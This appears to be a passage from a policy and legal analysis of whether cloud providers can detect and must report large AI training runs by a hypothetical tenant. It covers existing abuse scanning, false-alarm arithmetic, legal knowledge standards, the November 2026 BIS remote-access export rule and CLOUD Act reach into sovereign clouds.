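A provider that has sold T full protection can credibly say that it does not know what is in T's training script, but it cannot credibly deny knowing that T had 16,384 advanced chips running at high power for three months. This does not settle whether the law would treat the provider's choice not to find out more as knowledge.

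Even the narrower statement needs evidence. The provider may sell confidential computing, but T might not have switched it on, or might have protected only the servers that held its finished weights. The provider would need attestation results for the machines T used, preferably from a verifier the provider does not control, showing that the firmware was current and debugging mode was off. It would also need to show that it never held T's keys. An auditor could then check the support tickets, since a single log file containing the number of parameters would disprove the claim.

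## Lessons from existing scanning for abuse

Cloud providers already scan customer content. Google scans the memory of some customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency mining, Amazon compares stored photographs with known child-abuse images, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google check what customers send to hosted AI models. A regulator could reasonably ask why Tenant T's provider cannot look for frontier training in the same way.

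### Cryptocurrency mining in a machine's memory

Cryptocurrency mining means repeating one calculation an enormous number of times for a chance to earn newly issued coins. It is most profitable on somebody else's computers, so criminals who break into cloud accounts often use them to mine. Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which announced the company's scanner, reported that 86 percent of compromised cloud machines were used for mining.

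The scanner is built into Google's hypervisor. According to Google Cloud's May 2026 description, it reads the memory of a running virtual machine from outside, without pausing the machine or installing anything on it. It scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. It collects the names of the running programs, how much processor time each uses, fingerprints of the memory, the processor's performance counters and information about the code the processor has executed.

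The scanner can recognise a cryptocurrency miner by comparing the memory of running programs with fingerprints of known mining software, or by searching for patterns such as the fixed numbers used in the mining calculation. A criminal can change the fingerprint by altering the program, but the fixed numbers are harder to remove because a miner earns nothing unless it does the calculation the currency's network expects.

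Google sends the result to the customer, with the name of the responsible program if it can identify one. Google Cloud's *Execution*, the guide to one type of alert, explains how the customer should respond. The customer can usually confirm a match easily because it knows whether its staff meant to mine cryptocurrency. Neither document gives an error rate.

Customers authorise the scan by subscribing to the Premium tier of Google's security service. Scanning then starts automatically, but customers can switch it off entirely or for particular projects. It does not work on virtual machines that use confidential computing, and could not work on T's machines if T rented bare metal.

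### Security scans that customers switch on

The same Google service looks for rootkits, malicious programs that hide in the core of the operating system, by comparing that part of memory with its expected fingerprints. To find other malware, the service makes a short-lived copy of a machine's disk at least once a day and checks the programs on it against known signatures. It cannot scan the disk this way if the customer controls the disk's encryption keys.

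Google will also scan disks on machines that a customer rents from Amazon, but only if the customer subscribes to the Enterprise tier and enables the feature for AWS. Google then reads files held by Amazon at the customer's request.

Some tools help customers police their own users. AWS customers can buy image-matching software called Safer, made by the child-protection charity Thorn. Microsoft offers a tool that ranks the users of a customer's AI application by suspected abuse. The customer must send a user identifier with each request, and a language model then analyses the requests. Microsoft distinguishes this from its own abuse monitoring, which covers the customer's service as a whole.

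A provider could offer tenants a training detector as an optional service, as with malware scanning. A tenant might switch it on to support a declaration that it was only serving a finished model. But a customer that buys malware scanning wants to find malware, whereas a tenant hiding a training run would leave the detector off. A voluntary detector would therefore be most useful for helping honest tenants prove their declarations.

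### Fingerprints of known images

Amazon uses a tool called Safer to check uploads to Amazon Photos, its consumer storage service, against fingerprints of known child-abuse images, and human reviewers verify every match. In 2025 the service reported 21,437 images, affecting 3,069 accounts.

Google bans such material in its terms of service and combines automated detection with trained reviewers. Google says hash matching, which compares fingerprints, and machine learning accounted for 99.57 percent of the content it reported in the second half of 2025. This figure does not measure how often the software is right. Google reviews up to two appeals from users who lose their accounts and restores the account if one succeeds.

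Confirmed images go to NCMEC, the centre that opened the email in the *Ackerman* case. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files.

Customers who rent servers are in a different position from people who store family photographs. Amazon says outside hotlines alert it to suspected child-abuse material on its services, including AWS. In 2025 it received 676 such notices about 208 accounts, and found that 595 of the notices did concern child-abuse material. AWS customers resolved notices about them without further intervention 91 percent of the time.

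Amazon has also published an error rate, but for scans of its own training data, not customers' files. Before training its AI models, it checked billions of items from the public web and reported 1,098,047 images and videos to NCMEC. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that human reviewers later found 99.60 percent of them to be false positives. It confirmed 4,376 items and retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

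Amazon intentionally used an "over-inclusive threshold" when scanning its AI training data for CSAM, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. That was sensible for cleaning a dataset, because discarding a million harmless images from billions loses little, but it was a poor basis for reports to NCMEC, which says that Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained nothing it could act on. Those reports made up nearly three-quarters of the reports linked to generative AI that year. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society said that press coverage had given an earlier count of Amazon's reports without explaining what it meant.

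If "billions" means at least two billion items, the software wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless item in 1,800. Almost all of its alarms were still false because the images it searched for were rare. Frontier training is also rare among cloud customers, so scanning for it could produce mostly false alarms too.

### Prompts and answers on hosted AI models

Monitoring is technically easy on hosted models, since the provider already handles every prompt and answer. Microsoft described its procedure in July 2025:

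1. Software classifies prompts and answers by type of harm and severity.
2. Another program looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
3. An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged exchanges, without storing them.
4. If the automated review is not confident enough, an authorised employee may read the exchanges, with a manager's approval for the access.
5. Microsoft emails the customer if it confirms abuse. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends the service, unless the abuse is severe or repeated.

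As of May 2026, Microsoft did not state how long it keeps exchanges for human review. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, gave a limit of 30 days in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*. Customers with a Microsoft account team, or in an eligible programme, can apply to stop storage and human review, although Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. Approved customers can confirm in their account settings that storage is off, but automated review may continue.

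In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described monitoring of Bedrock, Amazon's hosted-model service, as "fully automated", with no human access to prompts or answers. By 4 November, the rules had changed. AWS was keeping all traffic to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, and its staff could review exchanges that a classifier had flagged. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask how they use the service, and it may suspend a customer that does not reply.

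Anthropic requires this retention for its most capable models on all three clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. OpenAI is testing a system meant to find such patterns without keeping customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the two companies as rivals on the issue.

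As of 23 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes Google's three sets of rules. The table compares them with Microsoft's and Amazon's.

| Service | What the provider may keep | Human review | Ways to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Flagged exchanges, for an unstated period | If automated review is not enough | Eligible customers may apply to stop storage and human review |
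| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | None described | Eligible customers may request zero retention |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Possible for flagged traffic | Eligible customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026 |
| Google's ordinary models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Possible | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from logging by default |
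| Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Only for customers on the online terms | A master agreement removes human review |
| "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Possible for flagged prompts | The model's developer may approve an exemption |

Customers consent by accepting the terms. Google requires a separate consent for each project that uses an Advanced AI model, and customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 must also let Google share the retained data with Anthropic. AWS says it does not share retained data with model developers. AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon blocks the request if a Bedrock customer chooses zero retention and then calls a model that requires retention. None of the three companies' documents includes how many customers the monitoring flags or how often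 it is wrong.

Providers also check some models that customers have adapted. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* says that AWS may run classifiers on the use of models that customers have customised with its Nova Forge service. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful answers and logs only whether the customer may deploy them. These checks concern how a model behaves, not how much computation its training took. But Microsoft's limited logging is a useful example for T, which would want any check on its training to record only whether its declaration was true.

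### How frontier training differs

| Target | Known signature? | Provider's financial interest | Unlawful? | Consent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised mining | Yes | Favours detection, since stolen machine time leads to disputed bills | Yes, if the miner broke into the account | Security subscription, which the customer can change | Low: the customer checks an alert |
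| Known child-abuse images | Yes | Favours detection, to protect the company's reputation | Yes | Terms of service | High: a lost account or a police inquiry |
| Malware, when the customer enables scanning | Usually | Favours detection, which the provider sells | Usually | Explicit choice | Low: the customer checks an alert |
| Misuse of hosted models | No, the software has to judge meaning and patterns | Mixed: the provider earns from use but misuse can harm it | Sometimes | Terms or project-level consent | Moderate: staff may read private prompts or suspend the service |
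| Frontier training | No, only patterns that other work can share | Opposes detection, since the provider earns from the run | No | None, unless the contract provides it | Low for a question, high for a report or suspension |

Mining is the closest technical match to training. Both keep processors busy for long periods, and the provider can look for mining with performance counters as well as in memory. But training has no equivalent of the fixed numbers in a mining program, and developers use much of the same software to train a small model on one chip and a very large one on thousands. If the provider found that software in T's memory, it would learn only that T was doing machine learning, which T has already said. To learn whether the run was large enough to matter, the provider would have to combine evidence from 2,048 servers.

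A provider's commercial incentives for detecting mining and for detecting training are almost opposite. A provider that stops an intruder from mining helps its customer and avoids a billing dispute. But T is paying about $71 million for its training run, and a provider that reported the run might lose the renewal. A regulator would therefore have less reason to trust a training scan that the provider ran alone than a mining scan.

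Frontier training is also harder to confirm. A reviewer can look at an image, and a customer can say whether it authorised a miner, but to confirm that a power reading came from frontier training, the provider would need an explanation from T or access to T's training settings.

### Two hundred false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10,000 large tenants, of whom 20 are training frontier models, and a detector that catches 95 percent of frontier training and wrongly flags 2 percent of other tenants. It would find 19 of the 20 but also flag about 200 of the other 9,980, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.19 percent.

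The provider can wrongly flag fewer tenants by checking the size of their reservations first. At 40 percent utilisation, a tenant needs about 3,250 H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Suppose 100 tenants have reservations at least that large, including all 20 that are training frontier models. The detector would still find 19 of the 20, and it would wrongly flag only one or two of the other 80.

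That is probably too optimistic, because the size filter removes the easiest cases, such as payroll systems, which are easy to tell apart from frontier training. A company that trains fifty smaller models on a large cluster looks much more like T. If the detector wrongly flagged 20 percent of these tenants, it would produce 16 false alarms along with the 19 correct ones. The filter would also miss a developer that split its work among several accounts or providers.

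Asking tenants directly reduces the number a provider has to check with a detector. Suppose 20 of a provider's 100 large tenants are training a frontier model, and 17 of them say so when asked. The provider then needs the detector only for the 83 tenants that said no.

| Method | Tenants the detector checks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
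| Detector alone | 10,000 | 19 | About 200 | 9% |
| Size filter, then detector | 100 | 19 | About 2 | 92% |
| The same, if 20% of other large tenants trigger it | 100 | 19 | 16 | 54% |
| Size filter, question, then detector at the 2% error rate | 83 | About 3, besides the 17 that declared | About 2 | 64% |

The last method has a lower share of correct alarms than the second, but it leaves only about five tenants to investigate. It also gives the provider written answers to compare with its readings. An answer as vague as T's "machine learning" would not count as a no, so the provider would have to ask again.

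All these calculations assume that the detector gives one verdict on each tenant, but Google's mining scanner runs every 30 minutes. If a training detector ran once a day with a 2 percent false-alarm rate and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 84 percent of innocent tenants at least once in 90 days. In practice the share would be lower, because the same tenants would tend to trigger it repeatedly. At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's test of declared workloads, a single chip would produce about 245 false alarms in 90 days. A provider would therefore have to see a pattern persist across many readings before treating a tenant as a suspect.

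The consequences of a mistake depend on what the provider does next. Emailing two hundred tenants to ask what they are running would be a nuisance, but reporting them to a regulator could expose innocent companies to investigation and leave officials with the problem NCMEC had with Amazon's reports.

### Normal practice or narrow exception

Supporters of monitoring can argue that scanning is already normal. Google scans the memory of subscribers' virtual machines twice an hour unless they opt out, which is far more intrusive than reading the power meter on a customer's racks. Amazon's changes to Bedrock suggest that customers will accept broader monitoring when a model they want requires it.

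The opposing argument is that customers accept scanning because it is narrow. Scans for cryptocurrency mining and malware look for specific things that most customers want to find, and Google promises to analyse only what is necessary to detect threats. If Google used the same scanner to look for lawful training runs, it would be searching for something that does not threaten the customer.

Hosted-model monitoring fits the second argument less well, since it can cover every prompt and its scope has grown quickly. But the largest customers have often obtained exceptions. Google exempts master-agreement customers from some logging and human review by default, and Microsoft offers its exemption mainly to customers with an account team. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps monitoring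 data in storage the customers control. T, with 16,384 chips, is the kind of customer that could negotiate similar treatment.

The second argument is therefore stronger for opening T's files, while existing practice gives reasonable support for checking T's chip-hours and power draw. Microsoft's procedure could serve as a model for such a check, with one change. Instead of having staff read a flagged exchange, the provider would compare T's declaration with its own meter readings. Before acting on any discrepancy, the provider would let T explain it or appoint an auditor.

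## What a provider must report, and when it counts as knowing

A provider that has compared Tenant T's declaration with its own meters may be fairly sure that T is training a frontier model. As of early December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law appears to require the provider to report a lawful training run simply because the run is large. But several laws impose duties on a provider that knows certain facts about a customer. Legislators could write a duty to report training runs in the same way, though they would have to decide what counts as knowing.

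The table lists five possible triggers for such a duty, from the hardest to meet to the easiest.

| Trigger | What an authority must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The provider was aware of the fact | US duty to report child-abuse images |
| Willful blindness | It believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a US patent case |
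| Awareness of high probability | It realised that the fact was very likely | US export rules |
| Reason to know | A careful company with the same information would have realised | Damages claims against hosting companies under the EU's Digital Services Act |
| Fixed size | The order or cluster exceeded a set figure | Cluster reports under Executive Order 14110, now revoked |

### Child-abuse images: reporting without searching

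US law requires online services to report apparent child-abuse images to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after gaining "actual knowledge" of them. The statute, section 2258A of the federal criminal code, does not require a service to monitor its users or search for such images. A service that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller.

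If Congress required cloud companies to report frontier training on the same terms, T's order and its answer of "machine learning" would probably not give the provider actual knowledge, because T could be training fifty small models. The provider would have actual knowledge if T declared a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run, or if an engineer repairing a fault read the size of the model and the amount of training text in a log. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the provider could not rely on the engineer having told no one.

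An internal memo would be harder to classify. If an analyst studied T's power draw and wrote that T was "almost certainly" training one very large model, the provider would dispute the government's claim that this was knowledge and call it an estimate. The child-abuse statute covers facts from which a violation is "apparent", so it does not require certainty. Under similar wording, the memo might well trigger the duty to report.

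### Willful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, so the product carried no US patent markings. The manufacturer then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. When SEB sued, the manufacturer argued that it had not known about SEB's patent.

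The Supreme Court ruled for SEB, holding that willful blindness can take the place of knowledge. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk", which the Supreme Court considered too weak because it required no active effort to stay ignorant. The case was about patents, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law.

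T's provider may already meet the first condition, because a compliance officer who has seen an order for 16,384 chips on one fast network could believe that large-scale training is highly probable. The second condition is harder to prove, because a provider that has never analysed its customers' power readings is not acting deliberately if it just carries on as before. But if it started deleting those readings the week after a reporting law passed, a court could reasonably infer that it wanted to stay ignorant.

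### Whether selling encryption is willful blindness

The provider chose to sell confidential computing, which prevents it from reading T's training settings. No court appears to have decided whether that choice could be willful blindness, but an older case about music offers some guidance.

Aimster ran a file-sharing service that encrypted what its users exchanged. When record companies sued, Aimster argued that it could not know which songs people were copying. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* (2003), the Seventh Circuit held that a service cannot escape liability by using encryption to avoid knowing what its users are doing. But the court also recognised that encryption protects privacy. It ruled against Aimster largely because its tutorial used copyrighted music as examples of files to share, and because Aimster offered no evidence that anybody used the service lawfully.

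A cloud provider can easily show that encryption has lawful uses. Hospitals and banks want to protect their records, and T wants to protect model weights that may be worth far more than the rental. If the provider sells encryption to every customer on the same terms, the sale to T is hard to describe as a deliberate attempt to avoid learning about T's training run.

The provider's conduct could change the answer. An email from a salesperson recommending encryption to T "so that we won't have to report you" would be strong evidence of willful blindness. A provider would also look bad if it switched encryption on only for customers whose reservations could reach a legal threshold, or if it stopped recording power draw when it switched encryption on.

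If T's order, bills or signed declaration are enough to trigger a duty, lacking a key to T's files also does not excuse the provider.

### Awareness of a high probability

US export rules define knowledge more broadly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the definition includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning more. Unlike in *Global-Tech*, officials do not also have to prove that the company took steps to stay ignorant. The regulations treat "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge," so the phrase can have a narrower meaning in export law than elsewhere.

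The US Commerce Department borrowed this definition in January 2024, when it proposed rules for American companies that rent out infrastructure. The companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report, within 15 days of knowing about it, any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity. The report would have covered who the customer was, how much computation the training run would use, when it would start and finish, and how the developer protected the model's weights.

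Suppose T were a German company and its cluster showed the regular rise and fall in power that large training runs produce. The provider would probably be aware of a high probability that T was training a large model. But Commerce had not settled which models were large enough to report. Executive Order 14110 set a temporary test that required both more than 10^26 operations in total and a cluster rated for at least 10^20 operations a second. T's cluster is rated at 1.6 × 10^19 in 16-bit arithmetic, about a sixth of that speed, so T would not have met the test even if it had renewed its reservation for years.

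Commerce took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. The part on training runs lost its main basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The identity checks come from a January 2021 order, so Commerce could revive them more easily.

### Reason to know, and hosting in Europe

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting company is not liable for illegal content that a customer stores if it does not actually know about the content, or if it acts quickly once it does. When somebody claims damages, the company loses this protection even without actual knowledge if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent and failed to act.

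In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the same wording in an earlier law. It asked whether a "diligent economic operator" would have recognised the illegality from the facts the company had. Those facts could come from the company's own investigation or from a complaint.

T's training is lawful, so the provider can know about the run without losing any protection. But if a group of authors sent the provider a sufficiently precise notice identifying pirated copies of their books in T's storage, the notice could give it actual knowledge, and it would then have to act. If T had encrypted its disks, the provider could not delete individual books, so it would have to ask T to delete them or cut off access to whole disks.

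Article 18 of the DSA also requires hosting companies to inform the authorities if they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An ordinary training run of any size would not trigger this duty.

### Size rules and the state AI laws

Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters, whether or not they knew what their customers were doing. The rule covered any cluster in one data centre that was rated for at least 10^20 operations a second and connected by a sufficiently fast network. That threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s, more than six times the size of T's cluster.

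California's legislature passed a similar rule in 2024 in Senate Bill 1047. It would have required operators of clusters of that size to identify customers that rented enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether those customers intended to train one, keep records, and be able to shut down their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers, so neither law requires T's provider to report merely because T is its customer. A provider that also trains its own frontier models, as Google does, has duties for those models but not for T's.

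### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since 2022, but those companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Demand for chips fell in China while neighbouring countries built data centres and supplied computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026). BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November to stop this, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

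The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips or the servers that contain them if the sender knows two things about the data centre that will use them:

- It provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP).
- The access is for companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent with its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

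Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.

**The arithmetic.** A chip's TPP is its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic,

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832.

The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each operation has half as many bits, so the result is the same. The provider therefore does not have to know which format T uses, as it would for California's threshold. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s exceed the limit. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would too, as would five of the 72-chip racks built with them. T's cluster has

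16,384 × 15,832 ≈ 259 million TPP,

more than 21 times the limit.

TPP measures speed, while the thresholds in the AI Act and the state laws are based on total operations. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, so the export rule can apply to customers far from training a frontier model. The threshold is also less than half of what each customer could have bought every year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the new rule repeals.

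Two data centres count as one if they are "linked", meaning they share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system. A digital connection is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule is unclear on whether a provider must add together the access it gives to separate restricted customers. A data centre that rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be over the limit if their access is added together, and well under it otherwise.

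**Customers of customers.** BIS explains in the rule's introduction that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is unrestricted but trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence".) T could therefore bring its cluster under the rule by training a model on contract for a Chinese carmaker, even if T were entirely German. Providing a finished model to the carmaker might be enough. It is less clear how much of the cluster would then count toward the limit, since T might use only a few servers to answer the carmaker's questions.

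**Data centres in the United States.** The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so National Law Review concludes that, as written, it does not cover computing power rented from a US facility. A provider could apparently rent all 16,384 of T's chips in Virginia to a Chinese company without triggering section 744.24, but would need a licence to rent the same company 758 of them in Malaysia.

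The licence requirement still applies after the chips arrive, because BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if nobody moves the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that this applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later restricted use will require one.

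A data centre does not need a licence to serve a restricted company's commercial recommender system, such as the software an online shop uses to rank products, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This exception does not cover systems that generate new content, so T's language model would not qualify.

### When silence counts as knowledge

The rule makes it difficult for a supplier to avoid the licence requirement by learning as little as possible about a data centre's customers. To show that it did not know about a restricted use, a supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any customers. If the data centre is unwilling or unable to provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before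 the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects companies to keep records of these checks.

The ownership question covers more than the licence requirement. A Chinese investor with a fifth of T's shares would not usually be T's ultimate parent, but might still have some control over T, and the provider would have to find out whether it did. BIS included ownership and control to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

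The presumption makes knowledge easier to prove than it is under *Global-Tech*. A supplier that received no answer might have no opinion about the data centre's customers, and would have taken no deliberate step to avoid learning about them. The rule would still treat it as knowing if it completed the sale.

None of this requires anyone to read T's files. The number of chips comes from the order, and ownership comes from company records. Only whether T is training a model for somebody else depends on what T is doing, and T's customer contracts would probably show this better than its training script. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) suggests that operators ask who signed the contract, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether the use has changed since installation. Encryption would not excuse an operator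 for failing to ask any of these questions.

### Tenant T in Malaysia with a Chinese parent

Now suppose that T's ultimate parent is in Shanghai and that T wants its 16,384 H100s in the provider's Malaysian data centre. T is a restricted customer, and its cluster is far above the limit.

If the provider has to buy the chips first, the supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 once it knows, or the law presumes it knows, who will use them. A second requirement applies to shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion by smugglers likely. An American provider would probably qualify for an exclusion from this requirement, which covers recipients headquartered in the United States as long as the supplier reports its shipments to BIS every month. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the exclusion does not displace other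 export controls, so the supplier would still need the licence under section 744.24.

If the chips are already in Malaysia and have been serving a local bank, the provider itself would need a licence before giving T access, because that would be a change of use. BIS decides applications case by case.

T might instead have started work before the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. To continue, a data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence, not merely apply for one, by 17 February 2027. The rule does not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks BIS has the 12 million threshold in mind. It is also unclear how this deadline fits with the general ban on unlicensed transfers.

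If T's 90-day reservation began before 19 November, it would end before 17 February. If BIS allows existing arrangements to continue until the deadline, T could complete the reservation, using about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, before the provider needed a licence. The provider would need a licence for any renewal that ran past the deadline.

BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. In its view, a 2023 rule required a licence to supply chips to a data centre if a restricted company was its exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. If the Malaysian site contained only H100s and T used its whole cluster, T would be the primary user unless the site had at least 32,768 H100s. BIS says that companies that violated the rule should voluntarily disclose the violation. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

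A licence application would give BIS the provider's records about T. The Stored Communications Act generally prohibits a provider from volunteering customer records to a US agency, so the provider should first get T's written consent to the disclosure. T would have good reason to agree if it wanted to keep the cluster.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

It is uncertain whether BIS had the power to make all of this rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A customer that rents computing power receives no item. BIS itself said so for years. WilmerHale quotes BIS guidance that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", the export regulations, because the provider does not ship or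 transmit anything controlled to the user.

BIS's best answer is that it is regulating the chips, not their rental. The 2018 Act defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, and export controls ordinarily set conditions on how foreign buyers may use American goods. This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker when the chips stay in the same building, under the same operator, and do the same kind of work for a new customer.

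The claim about past conduct seems weakest. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban on renting had been in force since 2023 without the industry noticing. Given the earlier guidance, companies could argue they had no fair warning.

Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, which should help a challenger. But the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal rules. A provider might have to wait for a penalty and then dispute it, which is a considerable risk with a cluster of T's size.

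Congress could settle the question for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand the 2018 Act to cover remote access to controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale reads BIS's support for the bill as a sign that BIS thought it needed more authority. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

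### What each trigger encourages

Under an actual-knowledge rule, a provider benefits from not looking. To avoid losing T's business, it could choose not to ask T about its plans, tell analysts not to study power readings and keep its engineers from writing memos. A willful-blindness standard would cover the worst of this conduct, but only if an authority could prove why the provider acted as it did.

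A presumption of knowledge means companies no longer gain by staying silent, but it encourages them to collect paperwork. Suppliers will ask data centres for statements about their customers, and data centres will ask the customers. Everyone in the chain gains from having a signed form on file and has much less reason to check whether it is true. T's subsidiary could state that its owner was a holding company in Luxembourg, and the supplier might not ask who owned the holding company. The broad definition of knowledge limits this problem somewhat, because a form gives little protection to a company that knows facts contradicting it. Investigators could also prosecute false statements.

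Under a size rule, a provider would gain nothing by staying ignorant, since it has to count its own chips to bill customers. But the rule would also name harmless users. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 large tenants, 20 of them training frontier models, the report would include the other 80, who might be weather forecasters or drug companies. Being named would do them little harm if officials understood that the report showed only the size of an order.

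Any fixed size threshold also gives customers a reason to stay just below it. A restricted company could rent 757 H100s at each of several sites, although the rule on linked data centres would probably stop it from using them together to train one model. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Separation would make the counting easier, but it might also help a customer split its order.

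A law on frontier training could require providers to ask tenants about rentals above a set size and report the answers. If a tenant rented more than about 3,250 H100s for 90 days, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, the provider would have to request a signed declaration and report either the declaration or the tenant's refusal. The provider would not have to judge whether the declaration was true, so it would gain nothing by avoiding information about the workload. T's provider would report either that T had declared a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP or that T had rented 16,384 chips and refused to say what they were for.

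## Inspection orders that conflict with sovereign-cloud commitments abroad

A *sovereign cloud* is a service whose operator promises to keep data and operations under the control of one country or region. Suppose Tenant T is a German company that moves its training run to an American provider's sovereign cloud in Germany, and Congress then requires American cloud companies to report large training runs. The provider would have to send the US government figures about the run that it may have promised T to keep in Europe.

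### How a US order reaches a German data centre

In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US prosecutors a customer's emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. The act requires communication and remote computing services to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored.

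American courts disagree about what counts as control. Some require that a company have a legal right to obtain the documents, while others require only that it be able to obtain them in practice. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the Ninth Circuit refused to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by the Swiss member of its international network, because the American firm had no legal right to obtain them.

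A parent company that owns all of a German subsidiary would struggle to argue that it lacks control over the subsidiary's data. German law lets the shareholders of a GmbH, the usual form of private company, give binding instructions to its managing directors. The directors can refuse unlawful instructions, but US courts tend to treat a foreign prohibition as a reason for restraint rather than as proof that the parent lacks control. The parent could also argue that its subsidiary is the only "provider" of the German service. No court appears to have decided either point for a sovereign cloud. According to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*, a University of Cologne opinion for the German interior ministry concluded that the CLOUD Act covers data in EU data centres.

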